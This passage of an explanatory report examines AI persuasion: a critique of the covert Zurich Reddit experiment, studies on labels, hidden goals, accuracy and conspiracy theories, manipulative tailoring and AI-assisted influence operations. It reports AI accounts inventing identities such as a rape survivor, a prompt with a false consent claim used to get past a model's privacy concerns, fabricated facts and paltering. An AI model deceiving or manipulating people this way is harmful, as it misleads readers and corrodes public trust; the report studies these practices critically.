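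The result rules out a very large benefit from this kind of tailoring, such as a doubling of the success rate. It is consistent with the small effect that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured in conversations, but also with many other effect sizes. The tailored replies used only five demographic guesses in addition to the post itself, which limited what tailoring could add. Nobody checked those guesses with the posters, so the 18.0% includes replies written for the wrong sort of person. That makes it a better guide to what a campaign would achieve than results from an experiment in which people fill in their own profiles.

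### The missing posts

The researchers discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts, or 55%. Random assignment made the three groups comparable at the start, but posters and moderators later deleted posts, often after the AI had replied. If one kind of reply led to more deletions than another, the remaining groups were no longer comparable.

Ten deleted posts would be enough to account for nearly all of the apparent benefit of tailoring. Suppose tailored replies unsettled ten unpersuaded posters enough that they deleted their posts. The tailored group's success rate would then have risen from 17.1% (29 deltas from 170 posts) to 18.1% (29 from 160). The researchers reported deletions only as a total, so outsiders can't tell whether anything like this happened.

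Discarding posts probably also raised the success rates of all three conditions. The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments in total and earned 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%, while the three rates in the interim results average 14.6%. The larger count may cover a longer period. It also includes follow-up comments, but these can't explain much of the gap, because Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, found that the 1,532 comments in a public archive were spread over 1,515 threads. A more likely explanation is that deleted posts seldom produced deltas. Someone who posts an opinion and then disappears won't award one, and their post may well be deleted for breaking the three-hour rule.

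Nobody can use the archive to repair the comparison either, because it doesn't record which condition each comment belonged to. More data of the same kind would not have helped much. If 55% of those 1,515 threads were also deleted, about 230 posts per condition would remain, and the margin of error on the tailoring effect would still be 7 points either way.

### Why the community-aligned replies did worse

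The community-aligned replies, which were written to match the forum's style, earned deltas about half as often as the generic ones. The difference is −7.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −15 to −0.5 if each condition had 160 posts. That is only just distinguishable from chance, and would not be after the usual correction for comparing three groups with each other.

If the difference is real, the style may not be the cause, because the community-aligned condition also used a different model. Three models wrote competing drafts of each generic reply, whereas one fine-tuned model wrote all 16 community-aligned drafts. These drafts were probably more alike, which would have given the judge less variety to choose from. Fine-tuning can also make replies worse, as it did in Cima and colleagues' study of counterspeech.

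The training data may also have been poorly suited to teaching persuasion. A model trained only on comments that earned deltas learns what those comments have in common, but unsuccessful comments probably share most of the same features, such as length, tone and the habit of conceding a point first. The model may therefore learn to write like a typical forum member, whose comments rarely earn deltas.

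A controlled test would compare the fine-tuned GPT-4o with the ordinary model, both with and without instructions about the forum's customs. Without that comparison, this experiment is weak evidence against community alignment in general. It does show that fine-tuning on a forum's most successful comments does not guarantee better results than a capable general model, though the fine-tuned model still earned deltas about three times as often as people did.

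### Comparing the accounts with people

The gap between AI and human commenters is far too large to be chance, but several things besides better argument could have widened it. For example, the researchers removed deleted posts from the AI figure but didn't specify whether they did the same for the human baseline. If they didn't, the human figure is too low by comparison. Even so, the AI accounts' rate across everything they posted was 7.7%, almost three times the human 2.7%.

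The researchers report that the advantage held when they adjusted for how soon each comment appeared. Speed was another possible explanation for it, since early replies do better on this forum.

The 2.7% is also an average over all members, including those who write only a quick sentence, so the comparison with individual members is more informative. The generic replies did better than 96.5% of the experts, who were members with at least 30 deltas. Human members can also choose posts on subjects they know something about, while the AI accounts had to answer whichever posts the software assigned to them. This evidence and the later experiments in which AI beat champion debaters make it likely that the models really were more persuasive than most members.

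The AI accounts also had an advantage over honest members because they could invent identities and experiences to suit an argument. Jaidka and Ahmed found first-person claims to an identity or experience in 43% of the archived comments. It is not known how much these lies contributed to the comments' persuasiveness.

Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, criticise the study for not controlling for bots, trolls, deleted posts or the way the delta system works. They suggest the researchers may have tested whether language models can persuade other language models. Some of the posters may have been bots, but random assignment should have spread them evenly across the three conditions, and human commenters were answering the same posters. The objections about deleted posts and deltas are more serious.

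The accounts may have taken deltas that people would otherwise have earned. A poster who reads thirty comments may find the same good objection in several and reward the first, which is likely to be the one an account posted after 15 minutes. The researchers could have tested this by leaving a fourth random group of posts alone and counting how many of those posters awarded a delta to anybody. The difference between that group and the others would have been the accounts' contribution, which could be much smaller than 17%.

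The researchers also wrote that the ranking of the tailored replies was approaching thresholds that experts associate with existential risk from AI. About 29 deltas from people who had invited counterarguments can't support such a strong claim.

### From disclosure to withdrawal

The ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences received the proposal for the experiment in April 2024. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the project was about whether AI could reduce polarisation in political discussion, and one of its four studies involved AI agents in online forums. The committee considered that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The committee's advice isn't binding.

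The university told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher left the university that September and began the study afterwards. It argued that the researchers were therefore responsible. The researchers state in their interim write-up that the university's ethics committee had approved the study.

The researchers contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished posting. The two sides corresponded for more than a month, and the moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university. According to NBC Miami's *Researchers secretly infiltrated a popular Reddit forum with AI bots, causing outrage*, the moderators wanted the university to advise against publication, review how the study was approved and commit to stronger oversight.

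The faculty's ethics commission investigated and formally warned the principal investigator. But it considered the risks minimal and the insights important, and replied that blocking publication would be disproportionate and outside its powers. On 26 April, the moderators told the forum about the experiment and quoted this reply. They also listed the accounts, including ones presented as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

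Two days later Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He wrote that neither the company nor the moderators had known about it in advance, and that Reddit had banned all the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the researchers.

By 29 April, the university had told reporters that the researchers had decided of their own accord not to publish. It promised an investigation and a stricter review process, in which the ethics committee would coordinate with online communities before an experiment began. In their first public statement, the researchers had apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended their decision to do so. Tom Bartlett, who covered the story for The Atlantic, said in New Hampshire Public Radio's *A controversial experiment on Reddit reveals the persuasive powers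 of AI* (2025) that a fuller apology followed on 6 May. In it, the researchers regretted the distress they had caused and promised not to use the dataset again. Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, had not opened a formal investigation when she spoke to Swissinfo, but was concerned about the profiling.

Reddit and the researchers also disagree about how well the accounts blended in. The researchers wrote that no forum member had ever raised a suspicion that AI wrote the comments. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the platform had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. Alpert and Adams report that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, though they find the order of events unclear. The two claims may both be true, since Reddit can look for signs of automation that members never see. But if Reddit removed accounts while the experiment was running,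 some posters may not have had the chance to reward a reply, and the AI's success rate would be an underestimate.

### The case for the experiment and the case against it

The researchers' main defence was realism, since most studies of AI persuasion rely on paid participants who know they are being observed. They told the moderators that revealing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

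The researchers also argued that the experiment benefited the public. Anyone who wants to manipulate a forum can set up the same system without consulting an ethics committee or disclosing it afterwards, and platforms can prepare better if they know how well it works. The researchers considered the forum an ethical place to test this because its members had asked for counterarguments.

The researchers cited as safeguards the human review of each comment and prompts instructing the models not to deceive people or lie about true events. They argued that the profiling used only broad demographic attributes and that its two steps protected users' privacy.

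These safeguards were weaker than they sound. Comments from invented rape survivors passed the human review, even though the prompts forbade deception. The Decoder found one account arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed, although Bartlett, in an article preserved by the AI Incident Database, quotes the researchers as saying that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions". The instructions to the model are also hard to describe as a privacy protection, because they included a false claim of consent to make it disregard privacy concerns.

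The ethics approval also gives the researchers only a limited defence. The committee had asked them to comply fully with the platform's rules, but the forum prohibited AI-generated comments. The moderators objected that the researchers had added the personalised replies without further review. Alpert and Adams make the same criticism, writing that the original approval was for values-based arguments.

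The central objection is that participants did not consent, but ethics committees sometimes waive consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva and a member of Switzerland's national advisory commission on biomedical ethics, says she would have checked that the study carried no more risk than daily life, that no other scientific method could answer the question, and that the knowledge would justify the downsides. She also says researchers should tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. When research takes place inside a community, its authorities must agree too, just as a school would have to.

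Hurst thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably disqualified the study from the low-risk category, since people don't share traumatic events in everyday life, though she admits she might not have foreseen this problem. The lack of permission was easier to foresee as a problem. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum gladly helps researchers who approach it beforehand, and pointed to a list of earlier studies. The Zurich researchers did not approach the forum until they had finished, so members could find out about the experiment only when it was too late to refuse.

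Some of the harm fell on people who had never received an AI reply. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Her concern is reasonable, because admitting in public that you were wrong is a small social risk, and people are less likely to take it if they may be conceding to a bot.

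The public benefit has to be weighed against all this, and it depends on how much the study could teach. Dominique Sprumont, who heads the research ethics commission of the canton of Vaud, told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics." That is too harsh a verdict on the whole experiment, which produced striking evidence that AI accounts can win over people on a real forum, but it is a fair criticism of the profiling. The researchers went through strangers' posting histories to test the effect of tailoring, but their sample was too small to settle the question. With about 160 posts per condition, the study could reliably detect an effect only if it was around 12 points or more, which the researchers could have worked out beforehand.

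### Whether consent would have spoiled the answer

Researchers can hide a lot from people who have agreed to take part in a study. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants gave informed consent, were warned about contentious content and could stop at any time. They learned only afterwards that they had been talking to a language model. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) went further and gave the AI a hidden incentive to influence people. An ethics board treated this as authorised deception. Participants had consented to the procedure, and the researchers excluded extreme scenarios and revealed the incentive in a full debriefing.

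Both studies took place in an artificial setting, which the Zurich researchers wanted to avoid. A study can get closer to ordinary life by running for longer. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots. One covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

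Realism therefore matters a great deal, as the Zurich team argued, but the effect was far smaller in the realistic setting than in the artificial one. Their own experiment is more like the open conversation than the eight weeks of quiet influence, because r/ChangeMyView is one of the few places where people seek out someone to argue against them.

Researchers could run a version of the Reddit experiment with consent. With the moderators' permission, they would recruit members who agree that, over the next few months, some replies to their posts may come from AI and that a model may read their old comments. Participants would learn which replies came from AI only at the end, when they could withdraw their data. Volunteers might be unusually relaxed about AI, or unusually suspicious of every commenter, and either would distort the comparison between AI and people. The comparison between tailored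 and generic replies would be much less distorted, because participants would be equally suspicious of both.

Consent would even have made the effect of tailoring easier to measure. Instead of relying on deltas, the researchers could have asked volunteers how strongly they agreed with their own post before and after the replies arrived. Volunteers who posted several times could have received both tailored and untailored replies. They could also have said whether the model guessed their age and politics correctly, which would have helped the researchers measure how much wrong guesses made the replies less persuasive.

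Warning forum members would have undermined only one of the team's findings, that members don't notice AI accounts when nobody has told them to look. If that question justifies waiving individual consent, it still doesn't require reading anyone's posting history or inventing a story about being raped. The team could have tested it with a few accounts posting generic arguments, with the moderators' knowledge and a prompt explanation to everyone who received one.

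## When persuasion becomes manipulation

The Zurich accounts deceived people about who was talking to them. A reply can also deceive readers about its purpose or the facts, and each kind of deception can occur without the others. For example, an AI posing as a nurse can quote accurate hospital statistics, while a campaign's openly labelled chatbot can invent false ones.

### Invented people

After the experiment, Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release an archive of the accounts' comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed all 1,532 of them. They had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model read each comment separately and pick out passages that fitted a set of definitions. By its count, 42.9% of the comments claimed an identity for the writer, such as a nationality, a profession or a history of trauma. These claims were false, because the writer was a language model. The analysis also found references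 to the identity of the reader or other people in 46.1% of the comments, and appeals to personal experience in 64.7%.

One account posed as a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital, according to the moderators' list preserved in the AI Incident Database. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that another account claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Other personas were more mundane, such as a tech worker who claimed to have met construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts.

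The percentages are less precise than they look. The published examples of comments that refer to the reader's identity include one that mentions only teenagers and one about American tourists, so the 46.1% includes a lot of general talk about groups. Jaidka and Ahmed reviewed 50 comments with an identity label and 50 without. They report no systematic errors, but don't say how many individual errors they found. The 64.7% for appeals to experience is the least certain of the three figures. For these appeals, they relied on an earlier study that had validated the same coding scheme on similar material, and one of their examples, a comment about why schools give detention, contains no first-person claim in the part they quote.

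Because the archive doesn't record each comment's experimental condition, nobody can tell whether the accounts fitted their invented identities to the reader. That would be the most worrying use of a profile. For example, a model that infers that a poster is a veteran could claim to be one too. It is equally possible that most of the invented identities came from the fine-tuned model, which had been trained on comments in which real people described their own lives.

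Readers can't detect an invented experience by reasoning about it, as they can a flaw in an argument. If a reply argues that a road charge will cut traffic because one did so in another city, the reader can see that one city proves little. If the reply says, "I drive my wife to dialysis every week, and the refund always comes within two days", the reader has only the writer's word for it, and asking for proof would be rude.

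Suppose the reader thinks the refunds are equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and that a real driver would be three times as likely to tell this story if the refunds were reliable. The story then raises her odds that they are reliable from even to 3 to 1, or 75%. But it came from a model instructed to defend the charge, which would have written it either way, so her odds should have stayed even. She reasoned well but reached the wrong answer because she mistook the model for a driver. Once she knows that accounts do this, she also has a reason to doubt the next driver, who may be real.

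### Revealing that AI wrote the message

Telling people that an AI wrote a policy argument seems to make little difference to how persuasive it is. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They said that an expert AI model or a human policy expert had written it, or didn't name an author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), even though nearly everyone who saw the label believed it.

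The conditions favoured the AI because the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, chosen issues on which few people have strong views, and described the model as an expert in the label. But Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found a similar result with 3,861 people and a news article about a proposed policy. The label made the article seem less accurate and the policy less interesting, but didn't change support for the policy.

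The main evidence on the other side comes from debates about Covid conspiracy theories. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people who believed such a theory argue with a chatbot. Some knew it was AI, and others thought it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The chatbot had the same instructions in both cases. Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7 points among people who knew the chatbot was AI and by 13 among those who thought it was human. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to feel less need to save face in front of a machine.

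The true gap is probably smaller than 6 points. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of that group. If those people had changed their minds only as much as the people who knew their partner was AI, including them would reduce the gap to 4 points. If they hadn't changed their minds at all, the gap would be under 2 points.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) used much the same method with conspiracy theories in general and found no meaningful difference between the labels. Ballot and colleagues suggest that health matters more to people personally and that people have grown warier of AI since the earlier study.

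*Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which a label on an AI-generated image reduced belief in the claim the image implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. It makes sense that labels matter more for pictures than for written arguments, because an argument is equally good whoever wrote it, while a picture of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if the street really flooded.

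Personal stories are more like pictures in this respect. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), some readers trusted stories less after learning that AI had written them, although others still valued the perspectives. An AI label would therefore probably weaken the driver's refund story more than an argument about property tax, but none of these experiments tested labels on political replies that relied on invented personal experiences.

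It is also unclear how labels affect tailored messages. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to reduce persuasion more if AI messages become more personal. But *Persuasion with Large Language Models* cites a study in which people rated messages matched to their personality as about equally persuasive whether or not they knew that AI had written them. These ratings don't show whether the messages changed people's opinions.

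### Hidden purposes

People who know they are talking to AI may still not know what it is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment that separated these two kinds of knowledge. In it, 1,500 British adults talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, and a third saw the label along with the chatbot's goal and its instructions, which included an order to hide that goal.

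| What people saw | Increase in support (points) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, goal and instructions | 6.3 |

At least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to a chatbot, so the label added almost no information. This makes the result a poor guide to forums, where readers assume that a person is writing. Revealing the purpose had a much clearer effect. People who knew the purpose looked harder for flaws in the arguments. They didn't leave the conversation early, and they wrote slightly more messages than the group without a notice.

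The experiment can't show which part of the notice mattered. Learning that a campaign has told its chatbot to conceal something may be enough to make people suspicious, whatever the chatbot is hiding. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), a general warning alone cut attitude change by about half. Telling people which side the AI would argue for had no measurable additional effect, so they may mainly need a reminder to be on their guard.

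However, people can be on guard and still judge badly. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT talked to 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told it to be truthful and to argue for the view most academic economists share. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favouring the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

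Without any message, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest message, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Among people who firmly held the misconception, 34% abandoned it without a message, compared with 22% with the strongest message. Participants who saw this message argued back more, as did people who knew the chatbot's goal in the British experiment.

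Here the suspicion made a correction less effective, so accusing an AI of bias can itself be a manipulative tactic. A party that wants its supporters to keep a false belief doesn't have to answer the AI's evidence if it can persuade them that the AI favours the other side. The accusation has only a limited effect, since people who saw the strongest version still changed their minds almost three quarters as much as everyone else.

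Noticing a chatbot's bias may protect people less than being explicitly told about it. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which partisan chatbots shifted people's policy opinions and budget choices, even against their own party's position. Recognising the chatbot's bias did little to prevent this, perhaps because people who recognise a bias assume they have already allowed for it.

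On r/ChangeMyView, everyone who replies to a post is openly trying to change the poster's mind, so disclosing that aim would add little. The Zurich researchers hid a different purpose, collecting data for an experiment. In a political campaign, the important secret would be who is paying for the reply and what they stand to gain. If a woman knows that a message about hospital exemptions came from the company bidding to run her city's road charge, she can still find the exemptions relevant, but she will want to check them elsewhere.

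Concealment also has a disadvantage for the sender. The covert chatbot in Kalla's experiment had to wait for a natural opening, which probably helps explain why it changed opinions much less than one openly persuasive conversation did.

### More persuasive and less accurate

In the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the changes that made AI more persuasive usually made it less accurate. The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and in a sample, its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. Choosing the replies that a scorer predicted would be most persuasive also made the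 Llama models less accurate, but only by about 2 percentage points.

The number of inaccurate claims rises faster than the percentage of claims that are inaccurate, because the persuasive versions also make more claims. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate, or about one per conversation. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or between six and seven.

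The falsehoods don't seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The inaccuracies probably arise because a model asked for many facts soon runs out of those it can state reliably and invents plausible ones. A campaign that keeps whichever version of its chatbot persuades the most people could therefore spread false claims without having asked for them.

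### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Most political questions have true facts on both sides, so a model can argue for either without lying. That is harder with conspiracy theories, the subject of *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

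| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Change when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
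| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Neither version of GPT-4o that was free to lie was measurably better at persuading people of the truth than of a false theory. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, because the standard model agreed to argue for the theory in 97% of conversations. In the first study, people also rated arguments for the theories as stronger than those against them, and their trust in AI rose more when it had misled them.

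Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its ability to promote the theories by about two thirds but barely affected its ability to debunk them. In 15% of the conversations it no longer argued for the theory, and it often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as persuasive as the standard model. This is consistent with the finding that invented facts added nothing on ordinary political issues, because honesty greatly weakens a persuader only when true facts can't support its case.

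GPT-5.2 behaved this way without the instruction. Although the researchers told it to argue for the theory, it did so in only 21% of conversations, and people who talked to it believed the theory 14 points less afterwards. Claude, Gemini and Grok mostly complied. Whether a model misleads people therefore depends on choices its developer makes, and a sender can switch to a more compliant model.

Under the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.6 points while making very few false claims, because it could select suggestive facts, leave out their context and place them side by side to imply something untrue. The researchers call this paltering. It resembles the road charge reply that mentions the hospital exemption but not that it lapses after a year. Fact-checking such a reply sentence by sentence will reveal no errors.

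More encouragingly, in the first study, a second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief by 19 points, to below its starting level. But the correction came immediately and from a source that admitted the deception, which a covert forum account would not do. Debunking also moved more people by 40 points or more (16%, compared with 7% for promotion).

In the fourth study, the researchers asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. Talking to a model that debunked the theory reduced the proportion who would share a post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while talking to one that promoted it increased that proportion by 9 points at most. People whom an AI has partly convinced of a false claim may not repeat it, which would limit its spread. However, the posts were an exercise and nobody published them.

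### When tailoring exploits a weakness

A reply can be honest about its author, its purpose and the facts and still use personal information about a reader against her. Suppose the woman with the sick husband often apologises in her old comments for being a burden on others. A model could tell her about the hospital exemption. Or, because she gives in easily to guilt, it could tell her, truthfully, that every car in the centre adds to the pollution that asthmatic children breathe. Air quality is a good reason for a road charge, but the model would be using it to exploit her guilt.

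A personalised reply is manipulative when the sender uses the reader's profile to find a point where her judgement is likely to fail, and persuades her by getting around it. Using the profile to find a fact she would want to consider can also make the reply more persuasive, but this isn't manipulation because it helps her to judge the question.

One way to tell persuasion from manipulation is to imagine that the reply included the reason for each point it made. "I mention the exemption because you drive your husband to hospital" might unsettle her, but the exemption would still be relevant. "I mention the children because you seem prone to guilt" would give her a reason to resist the appeal. The test works less well as an experiment, because people also resist honest arguments when they learn that somebody wants to persuade them. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study lost half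 its effect this way, although its instructions stayed the same, so such a loss doesn't prove that the lost half was due to manipulation.

The usual defence of tailoring is that people do it too, and that the good ones do it most. A doctor explains an operation differently to an engineer and to a frightened teenager. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites field experiments in which deep canvassing, which uses personal stories and sympathetic questions, changed entrenched attitudes for a long time. Few people would call deep canvassing manipulation, but someone who objects to all tailoring would have to object to it.

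Canvassers tailor their arguments too, which is a good reason to doubt that tailoring is always manipulative, but they differ from covert accounts in ways that matter. A canvasser adapts, in plain sight, to what the voter chooses to say on the doorstep, while a covert account adapts to years of comments the voter wrote for other people. A canvasser who frightens a lonely pensioner may also have to face her neighbours. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch make a similar point about accountability, and they found that the public shares some of these concerns. In their survey experiment, 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons judged campaign outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy when it came from AI rather than a person. But participants also judged outreach more harshly when it openly aimed to persuade rather than inform, so some of what people dislike about AI persuasion is the attempt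 to persuade, whether or not AI is involved.

People's convictions also limit how far they will tailor an argument, whereas a model can be used to tell a driver that the charge will stay low and an environmentalist that it will soon rise. Somebody may notice the contradiction on a public thread, but nobody would in private messages.

The moderators of r/ChangeMyView also objected that the researchers had targeted people "in personal ways that they did not sign up for". This objection concerns privacy and consent, so it applies even if the reply is honest, considerate and unpersuasive. The small effect of tailoring in experiments therefore does not justify secret profiling.

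An AI can exploit some weaknesses without a profile of the reader, because almost everyone has them. Jaidka and Ahmed searched the Reddit comments for appeals to well-known mental shortcuts, which they treat as manipulation. In 44% of the comments, they found encouragement to judge how common something is from a vivid example. But using a vivid example isn't enough to show manipulation, since people who argue honestly do it all the time, and Jaidka and Ahmed give no comparable count for human comments.

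A scorer that picks the most persuasive draft cannot make these distinctions. It is trained on which replies changed people's minds, but not on whether they did so by informing readers or by wearing them down. If guilt works on a reader, the scorer will come to give higher scores to drafts that use it, just as the most persuasive chatbots came to make more false claims. To avoid this, a sender would have to reject some of the drafts most likely to persuade.

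## Influence operations and how far they reach

An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort to shift public opinion or debate. The people who run one have little reason to reject a persuasive draft for being manipulative. Language models have made most of their work cheaper, but they still have to get their messages in front of people, and most of the operations that AI companies have exposed reached only small audiences.

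### What an operation gains from AI

Without a language model, someone who wanted 200 accounts to argue about a referendum in Spanish and Portuguese would need staff who write both languages well and can remember which account poses as a retired teacher and which as a student. A model can translate, follow a written description of each persona, and vary its wording so that the accounts agree without repeating each other. It can also respond to what each poster wrote and, since profiling is now cheap, tailor the reply to that person.

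The best-documented benefit of AI to influence operations is that they can publish more. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia that published more after it began using generative AI. People found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the older ones. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) recall in *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the network analysis company Graphika, that researchers had also expected AI to make operations more sophisticated. The pair found that campaigns had become faster and larger, but they call the material "AI slop".

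Better language can help an operation more than volume does. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, says in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that AI helped Iranian operators write articles that legitimate outlets published. He thinks they would have found this much harder a few years ago.

Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in a report carried by Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps influence operations with volume and translation but not with distribution, which is the main difficulty. Replying to other people's posts partly solves this problem, because the poster and the thread's readers are already there. But a platform may show a new account's reply far down the page, where hardly anyone scrolls.

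### Changing one mind or faking a crowd

To change one person's mind, an operator needs an argument that suits that person. The quality of the arguments matters much less for making a view look popular, which takes many accounts that seem to hold it.

Say 20 people have commented on the woman's post about her city's road charge, and 8 of them support the charge. If ten fake accounts posing as residents join them, support in the thread rises from 8 in 20 (40%) to 18 in 30 (60%). Someone reading the thread to find out what her neighbours think would wrongly conclude that most of them support the charge. In a thread with 2,000 commenters, the same ten accounts would raise support from 40% to only 40.3%. Faking a crowd is therefore easiest in small discussions, such as those in a town's Facebook group or under a local news story.

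The onlooker goes wrong by counting the ten accounts as ten people. Suppose she treats each neighbour's support as slight evidence that the charge is a good idea, enough to multiply the odds by 1.2. Ten independent supporters would multiply them by

1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2,

which takes her from even odds to 86%. Ten accounts with one operator should hardly move her. Fitting their comments to the original poster would do little to fool her, but variety would. A nurse and a shopkeeper who reach the same conclusion for different reasons look more independent than two people with the same argument.

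Operators have tried this with mixed success. Blog Watch's *OpenAI cracks down on AI-Generated Propaganda in the Philippines* describes one campaign that flooded the comments under posts by news outlets such as ABS-CBN. Most of the accounts had blank profiles and no friends or followers, and their comments drew very few likes, replies or shares. The campaign may still have had some effect on onlookers, because people can notice which way a comment section leans without liking anything in it. But such crude accounts would probably not fool many people.

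An influence operation can also use many fake personas to target one person. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes personas posing as Americans and Chinese immigrants who encouraged an influencer to keep criticising the United States, a tactic OpenAI thought was new. The influencer already agreed with them, so they did not need to persuade anyone. If their encouragement led to more such posts, the operation would reach the influencer's real followers.

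The strongest evidence that an operation can change what people talk about involves human influencers, not AI replies. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren about a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. The campaign invented stories that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxuries, and used influencers to spread them to communities likely to believe them. Linvill and Warren tracked 11 of the stories on X over a year and a half. Each story contained a word that almost nobody had used about Zelenskyy before, such as "Cartier", so the researchers could count the posts that mentioned both. In the week after a story appeared, posts about it made up about 8% of all posts about him on average.

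That 8% is a large share, but a post that mocked the Cartier story counted as much as one that repeated it, so the figure doesn't show how many people believed the stories. The 11 stories also probably spread more than most, because they were well documented and stories that nobody repeats seldom are. Linvill argues that changing what people talk about can be as powerful as changing their minds, because politicians may mistake what people post about for what they believe.

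### The Russian and Iranian fronts

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign that had used ChatGPT. OpenAI scores the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, according to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026).

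The Russian operators worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They ran a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, with an invented leader called "Mia Clark". Real local researchers, who apparently had no idea whom they were working for, wrote most of what the centre published. NPR reports that, according to OpenAI, the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their own superiors, and AI-made fakes were a minority of the work.

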